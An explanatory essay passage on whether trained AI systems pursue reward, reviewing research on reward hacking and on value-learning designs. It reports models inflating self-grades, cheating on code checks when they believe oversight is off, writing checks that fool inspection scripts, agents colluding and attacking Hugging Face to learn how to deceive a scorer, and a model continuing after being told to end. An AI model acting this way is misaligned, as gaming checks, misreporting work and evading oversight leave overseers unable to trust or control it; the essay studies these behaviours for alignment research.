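Turner's argument doesn't cover systems that learn a model of the world, use it to predict the results of different plans and pick the best. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes explains why such a planner need not aim at reward, even though it compares plans by how much reward it expects. The reward function scores only what actually happens, so the planner has to judge a plan in advance with its value function, which it has learned from past rewards. Training brings the value function closer to the reward function, but the two can differ for a plan unlike anything the system has tried.

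Byrnes gives a human example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug very highly, but only after they had taken it. Their value function scores taking it badly beforehand, so they never do. Some people go further and change their future rewards to match their present values. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent editing it.

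Learning about the reward signal doesn't automatically create a desire for it, because the value function changes only when reward differs from what the learner predicted. Suppose a child gets a reward of 1 from each candy, and each time the prediction moves halfway towards the actual reward. After one candy the child predicts 0.5, after two 0.75, and after ten 0.999. Years later the child learns that candy works by producing certain signals in the brain. Those signals predict the reward as well as candy does, but the remaining prediction error is only 0.001, so the child develops almost no desire for the signals themselves. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". He distinguishes a weak desire for reward, other things being equal, from a strong one that excludes all other desires, and thinks the weak kind is more likely.

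This protection lasts only as long as the predictions stay accurate. If a grader starts to reward something other than the task, prediction errors return, and training again pulls the value function towards whatever the grader rewards. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says this process tends to go too far, fitting the agent's motives to the reward function closely enough that the agent exploits the function's mistakes. Stopping the process early leaves motives that may generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes doubts that a planner has to want reward, but this doesn't make him more optimistic about what it will do.

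### Task, score or correlate

A trained system might pursue the task its designers had in mind, the score, or a correlate, meaning something that went along with both in training. For a coding assistant, the task is a program that works, the score is the number the grader will give, and a correlate might be getting the visible tests to pass. All three fit a good training record. They lead to different behaviour in situations like these:

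| Situation | Pursues the task | Pursues the score | Pursues passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible test demands a wrong answer, and the grader uses it | Keeps the program correct | Gives the wrong answer | Gives the wrong answer |
| The system learns that the grader now ignores the tests and rewards short programs | Keeps the program correct | Writes short programs | Still gets the tests to pass |
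| The system learns that nobody will score the work | Finishes the program | Has no reason to finish | Still gets the tests to pass |

Cheating is therefore evidence against the task hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the system is aiming for the score or for something correlated with it. An experimenter can distinguish these aims by changing only what the system believes about the score. A system that wants to please the user may treat the grader's preferences as a clue to the user's, so the experiment has to put the two in conflict. A system that recognises that it is in an experiment may also give whichever answer it expects to score well.

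### Cheating that needs no motive

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* clearly demonstrates cheating, but the result falls short of this test. The study used REINFORCE to train two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit sums and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

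When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure determined the reward, both were about 0.20. Grades on this task exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So about 0.37 of the inflation came from the link to reward, and the rest was overconfidence that the models showed anyway. Inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but its accuracy was still about 0.75.

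The paper proves that a reward maximiser in this position would always give itself the highest grade. But a model needn't be a reward maximiser to do this. High grades brought high rewards, so the update made high grades more probable, whatever the model was aiming at. A fixed habit of writing down a large number would produce the same results. The researchers could have tested whether the trained model was seeking reward or following a habit by telling it that low grades now earned the reward and checking whether its grades fell. The flattery that models have learned from user ratings can be explained in the same two ways.

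### Cheating that depends on the check

Some models adjust their cheating to what they believe about the check. *Why do models task game* examines cases in which a model appears to complete a task without doing so. In one test, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automatic test for speed and appearance was down. In one run, the model reached the target by spoiling the charts, noted in its written reasoning that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready. The model did this in only 2 of 77 runs.

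The researchers restarted that run many times from a point just before the decision. When they added a notice that the test was working again, the model no longer cheated. A notice that the test was still out of service had little or no effect, so the first notice did more than remind the model that a test existed. If the model had simply been in the habit of marking work as ready whatever the circumstances, it would have done so after either notice. The researchers present this as proof that beliefs about oversight can drive such cheating, not as an estimate of how often they do.

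In another test, the model had to add a check to a code library with 258 existing errors. The check was supposed to examine every file and block faulty code, and the model then had to get its own work past it. In 69 of 100 runs it left the errors in place, usually by writing a check that looked only at newly changed files. The researchers then told the model that the check would be inspected. Cheating fell less when the inspector was a simple text-matching script than when it was a senior engineer. The model often guessed which words the script would search for and included them in a check that still let the errors through.

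These adjustments are evidence against both a fixed habit and devotion to the task. They don't show exactly what the model's goal is, which might be a high score or just work that passes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment that comes closer to separating the hypotheses. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

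They could not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt. When they tried, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. So they further trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals, which described the preferences of the grader and of someone else as established facts. In one version, for example, the grader likes a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, called a comprehension, while users prefer an explicit loop. In the other version the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how a model behaves. The measure is

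$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses feature $f$. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. A positive gap means that it follows the grader, and a negative one that it follows the users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to each please a particular party. On short programming tasks, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

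They then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The grader's influence clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

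Another experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and the task was hard to complete without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing by any means and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped what the grader and the leadership favored.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
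|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers usually compare such results in log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale the difference grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. A model loyal to its developers would have broken its promise less often in the first column, where the leadership wants honesty, and a model with a fixed habit would have broken it equally often in both columns. The late version did what it believed the grader rewarded. Its 87% is also close to its rate before it had read any documents, so it may already have assumed that graders reward finished work.

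This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care about the score, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways, though that would not easily explain why the late version responded so much more than the early one. The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

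### Does learning to cheat create the desire?

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both models had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Before this training, gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in favour of the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops. Afterwards, the gap was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than editing tests.

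Højmark and colleagues connect this with a 2025 study from Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which rewarding a model for overt cheating also made it behave worse on prompts unlike those in its training. They think such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from the task. The spread of bad behaviour doesn't by itself show that a model wants reward, because a general readiness to break rules could spread in the same way. A method called inoculation prompting partly prevents the damage by changing the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour is no longer forbidden. This suggests that some of the harm comes from the conflict between what developers want and what they reward.

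Anthropic has also looked for internal representations of the grader in its models. According to the company's reports, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. Fable 5 therefore represented its grader, and the representation helped it earn reward.

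Written reasoning is a less reliable guide. DeepSeek v4 Pro often decided to give an honest answer to an impossible programming problem, then wrote that it wanted to pass, and cheated. *Why do models task game* reports that regenerating the reasoning without such statements reduced the cheating rate by only about 5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, so the statements may do little to cause the cheating.

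### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

An incident in July 2026 provided an accidental test of agents' beliefs about scoring. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation group METR and for Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

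The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct final answers by an illegitimate route. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers reached in the wrong way. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer didn't read the record, and the agents could have earned perfect scores by handing in the answers they had.

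These agents held back correct answers because of what they believed about the scorer, as one would expect if they were pursuing the score. An agent devoted to the task would have looked for a legitimate solution and reported that there wasn't one, and an agent with a simple habit of handing in correct answers would have submitted them. However, the incident had no comparison group, and the investigators studied only agents that had joined the exchange of messages, so we can't tell from it how common this motive is.

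### Motives that the score doesn't explain

To gather information for the others, some of the same agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, which a pure reward-seeker would not do. Wijk and colleagues found that organisers often recruited agents that had little of their budget left, and in one case an organiser argued that the agent had no score to lose. That would explain why such an agent didn't refuse, but not why it helped. The investigators found that agents were generally inclined to help peers.

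DeepSeek v4 Pro's response to partial credit doesn't look like simple score-maximising either. In one programming problem, five of the six tests were correct and the sixth wrongly treated 7 as not prime. Under one scoring rule, an honest program earned 5/6, so cheating would gain 1/6. Under the other, failing any test meant a score of 0, so cheating would gain a full point. A model that only maximised its score and expected no penalty would have cheated under both rules. DeepSeek cheated more often when honest work earned nothing than when it earned partial credit, but the amount of partial credit made no difference. It seems to have been avoiding total failure more than maximising its score.

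In another test, the researchers told models that the project was over, nobody would keep their changes and no further work was necessary. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying to make the charts faster, and Gemini sometimes continued even after being told to end the session. No user wanted the work, and there was apparently no score to gain. A model might keep working because it suspects that someone is still grading it, but a simpler explanation is that training had strengthened a drive to finish problems, which had always coincided with both doing the task and scoring well.

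Such behaviour doesn't all have to come from reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties examined in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The paper cautions against applying this finding to other families of models. The finding doesn't contradict the o3 results, which compare stages of reinforcement learning within one model, but it means that a finished model's bad behaviour is weak evidence of how reward affected it.

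Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges that current misalignment is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and evaluations. That fits the evidence better than either simple view. Reward doesn't automatically become a system's goal, as Turner rightly argued, but his critics were right that training can push a system towards it. The argument from rationality describes an agent whose only goal is reward, and none of these experiments has found such an agent.

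*Fitness-Seekers* proposes a more direct test of whether a system would choose reward over everything else. Developers would put the system in an isolated container, truthfully offer it full control of its own training, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A system that cared only about its present reward should accept, even if it knew that the developers would then not release it. Getting the system to believe the offer is difficult. If developers trained it to refuse, it might learn only to distrust such offers. A system that wanted above all to be the version they released would refuse without being trained to, so a refusal wouldn't show that it cared about the task.

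## Can a learner treat reward as evidence about the goal?

Some researchers want to build learners that aim at whatever the designer wants, start out unsure what that is, and use reward as evidence about it. Such a learner would use reward the way a doctor uses a thermometer to check whether a patient's fever has fallen. The doctor could lower the reading by dipping the thermometer in cold water, but she has no reason to, because she would learn nothing about the patient from the new reading. Training on a reward model doesn't produce this kind of learner, and neither does Silver and Sutton's adjustable mixture of signals, because in both cases the learner still maximises the number that people's feedback has shaped.

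Daniel Dewey proposed a general design of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He complained that reinforcement learning can only define agents that maximise the reward they observe, even when a designer hands out that reward for things people want. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, has a set of candidate utility functions, each of which scores every possible course of events. It picks the action

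$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and $P(h \mid a)$ is the chance of that history after action $a$. $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. So the agent scores each possible future by averaging the utilities that the candidate utility functions assign to it, giving more weight to the functions that the evidence in that future would support.

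The designer has to supply $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence. Because the agent's own actions are part of $h$, the agent may be able to raise its score by producing evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

### Learning a utility function from rewards

Everitt and Hutter turned the idea into a design called value reinforcement learning, which uses the reward as the evidence. A person looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent receives the reward through a sensor that it may have tampered with.

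In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. Under both hypotheses, a neutral position is worth 0. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and tampers with its sensor so that it shows a reward of 1. Only the second hypothesis predicts that reward after a loss, so the agent becomes certain that losing is worth +1. This is more than the 0 it would get from a neutral position, so the agent chooses to lose and fake the reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions, a value reinforcement learner ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

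Their remedy has the agent predict its reward in two ways. It uses its model of the world, which includes the sensor, to predict the reward it will receive, and its beliefs about the utility function to predict the reward an accurate sensor would give. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, the first prediction is a reward of 1 for certain, while the second gives that reward a probability of only 1/3. The rule therefore excludes fixing the sensor, and the designer doesn't have to list every form of tampering. With an accurate sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

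Under this rule, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. A simpler agent that scored every plan by its current beliefs about the goal would have a reason to stop itself from learning, as the realistic agents do.

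In a toy test with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. To set its initial beliefs, it needed two states that the researchers knew to be free of tampering. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

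For Alice, the most serious limitation is the assumption that the person's reward is correct. If a user sincerely enters a 9 because the agent flattered them, nobody has tampered with the sensor, and the agent learns that flattery is worth 9.

### Lava that the designer never tested

Designers make mistakes when they write rewards, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a method around that fact. The learner treats the reward function itself as an observation about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that she is more likely to choose a reward function if it produces behaviour that she truly likes in her tests:

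$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true return of the behaviour that } \tilde r \text{ produces in the tests}\big)$$

$\tilde r$ is the reward function the designer wrote, $r^*$ is the one she has in mind, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable $r^*$ from $\tilde r$.

Suppose Alice builds a robot to cross a yard. In her tests, it can take either four squares of dirt or four squares of grass. Her reward function gives −1 for each dirt square and −2 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. The function gives 0 for lava, because she never thought of lava.

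The robot now infers what she meant. If those numbers for dirt and grass reflect what she wants, the dirt route has a true return of −4 and the grass route −8. With $\beta$ at 1, and a grass-favouring reward function as the only alternative, she would have picked a dirt-favouring one with a probability of $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-8})$, or about 98%. If she preferred grass by the same margin, that probability would be about 2%. So if the robot initially assigned equal probability to both preferences, it now assigns a probability of about 98% to her preferring dirt.

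The learner's beliefs about lava haven't changed. Suppose it initially gave equal probability to three possible true rewards for a lava square: +10, 0 and −10. The tests contained no lava, so all three would have led to the same behaviour there, and the designer's choice of reward function is no evidence for one over another.

The robot then encounters a yard where the short route crosses two dirt squares and one lava square, and the detour crosses six dirt squares. We assume the reward for dirt is known, to keep the arithmetic simple.

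| True reward for lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that took Alice's reward function literally would drive through the lava. A robot that maximised the average reward across the goals she might have would do the same, because the goals that make lava good and those that make it bad cancel out. Uncertainty about the goal therefore isn't enough to make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan that does best in its worst case, and it takes the detour.

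The same approach could help the can-collecting robot. If Alice forgot to include a penalty for needing a rescue and no battery ever died in her tests, the robot would treat a flat battery as it treats lava. But if batteries did die in her tests and she kept the reward function anyway, the robot would conclude that she didn't mind dead batteries.

In simulations, the method greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava. It also helped when the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. It did less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier's labels for each square (dirt, grass or target). The robot then had to use a weighted sum of the raw numbers to explain behaviour based on those labels, which is harder than when her reward is itself such a sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid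 good things too, such as a giant pot of gold.

More recent methods also treat a written reward function as a draft that may be wrong. In the worst-case training of Liu and colleagues, situations that the base policy never visits correspond to lava. One version of their method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, so the designer can see from the worst-case weights where her proxy is most vulnerable. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people instead compare the behaviour that a proxy produces with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the proxy only where it wrongly gave a high reward. This worked much better than learning a reward from scratch on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, although the learner still maximises the repaired reward.

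### Games with a shared reward

In the designs above, the person supplies evidence and the learner interprets it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats both as players in what researchers now call an assistance game. Both receive the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to infer this from what the person does. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so one that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee without wanting coffee itself.

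In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the person makes two staples, and the robot infers that $\theta$ is below 1/3. Its average estimate of $\theta$ is then 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, a mixed batch is worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

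The person also has a reason to teach the robot. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, when a mixed batch would be worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Many methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible, which here would lead the robot to make only staples.

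The robot also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose Alice's assistant is 60% sure what a user means. Acting on the right interpretation is worth 10, and acting on the wrong one is worth nothing. Asking the user a question would settle which is right but subtract 1. Acting at once is worth 6 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant asks. If it were 95% sure, acting at once would be worth 9.5, and it wouldn't ask.

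### From office supplies to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both receive +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

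PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to place hardly any blocks because most of the ones it placed early in training were wrong. Even its best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero splits the work between a neural network, which predicts the finished house and the player's next moves, and a search procedure, which uses those predictions to plan. With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

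Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that imitated an expert human helper. With their most lifelike simulated player, the imitating assistant built about 3% of the house. AssistanceZero built 26% and cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

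They also sketch how to train language models this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it would gain by fooling the judge, so the judge's score would be another proxy.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models without any training. Their assistant writes down several guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while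 asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often the more they reasoned. The users were also language models, but the assistant's model of a user differed from the simulator, which makes the test somewhat more realistic.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, the two earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are in fact the same.

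The guarantee requires the assistant to see the true reward after every round, which Alice can't arrange when the reward is happiness. It also requires that the person's preferences not change in response to what the assistant does, though they may change for other reasons. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without this second condition. Users of a real assistant may well come to want different things because of what it tells them.

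### A child who chooses which parent to ask

If a learner can affect the evidence about its goal, it may steer towards a goal that is easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which is right. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking is the easier goal to satisfy.

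Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It asks its mother, because that leads to a score of 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change what it should expect to learn. The child will rig the result even if asking its mother loses it 1 point. It then scores 9, although asking its father would be a point better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

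The learner may also avoid learning what the goal is. Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the child knows this. Under its rules, the two careers count as equally likely to be right until it asks, so pursuing the money without asking scores 5, half of 10. Asking would reduce the best available score to 1, so the child never asks. A simulated Q-learner in a small grid also learned not to ask.

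Now suppose the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer. It can't expect to do better by asking one parent than the other, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process influenceable. A process is uninfluenceable only if facts outside the learner's control determine the goal, as when the parents always agree and asking either one reveals what both think.

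An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the swap doesn't rig anything. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

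Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that function itself. If the designers instead specify the function that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by forging the contents, because a forgery is no evidence about what would have happened without the agent.

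This solution requires the agent to work out what would have happened in a world without it, and the designers to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting the goal therefore give the agent a way to influence it.

### The learner's picture of people

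Even a learner that doesn't steer the evidence has to interpret it correctly. Suppose half of Alice's users are happy. A happy user gives a high rating 80% of the time and an unhappy one 20% of the time, so after a high rating the assistant should be 80% sure that the user is happy. Now suppose unhappy users also give high ratings 80% of the time when the assistant flatters them. A high rating after flattery then carries no information about whether the user is happy, so the probability stays at 50%. An assistant that knows this gains nothing by flattering people for good ratings, but one that doesn't will take those ratings as evidence that it is making people happy.

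The design can remove the incentive to flatter only if the assistant has an accurate model of how flattery affects ratings. In experiments with a simulated teacher, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed the teacher to be. The robot did best when it expected some mistakes. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstrations, and if it assumed near-perfect behaviour, many different goals would have led to the same demonstration, so it couldn't tell them apart.

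Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players trained only to earn reward were poor models of people. They completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players completed 25%. Simulated players that imitated recorded human moves predicted people's actions much better but built too slowly, completing only 9% in the same time. Those that combined imitation with planning came closest to the human pace, at 26%. The recordings came from just five people, and building a house from a visible blueprint is far simpler than deciding what would make one's life go well.

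### When the learner is nearly sure

A value learner defers to people because they know something it doesn't, so it defers less as it becomes more confident. Suppose Alice objects to 99% of bad plans and, by mistake, to 1% of good ones. If her assistant is 90% sure that a plan is good and she objects, the probability falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule, and the assistant should drop the plan. If it was 99.9% sure beforehand, her objection lowers the probability only to about 91%. If a good plan would help as much as a bad one would harm, the assistant should then go ahead despite her objection.

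This is reasonable if the 99.9% is justified. But the assistant may have reached that figure with a faulty model of people, or its list of candidate goals may not include the right one. More evidence won't fix either problem, and may make the assistant more confident in whichever wrong candidate fits best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless the learner initially gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if their robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would represent what Alice wanted.

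### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent may rewrite its own reward function, which designers can prevent by having it evaluate plans with its present one. The hard problem arises when an agent has to learn its goal from people. Their feedback is then part of the world the agent acts on, so it may gain by corrupting the feedback or by changing the people who give it. (Faking the inputs to a fixed reward function, for example by covering a camera, doesn't fit neatly into either category.)

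In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that part of the difficulty would remain even if a machine could learn human values and express them in its own concepts. Telling it to maximise those values while it is still uncertain about them may give it perverse incentives, as with the child who chooses which parent to ask.

The envelope method removes the incentive to steer, but Alice's assistant would then aim at what its users would have wanted if they had never spoken to it. Someone who asks for help suing a neighbour may, after good advice, sensibly decide to settle, and a rule that excludes all influence would ignore that change of mind. Allowing some influence requires separating advice from manipulation, and none of these designs gives a learner a way to do that.
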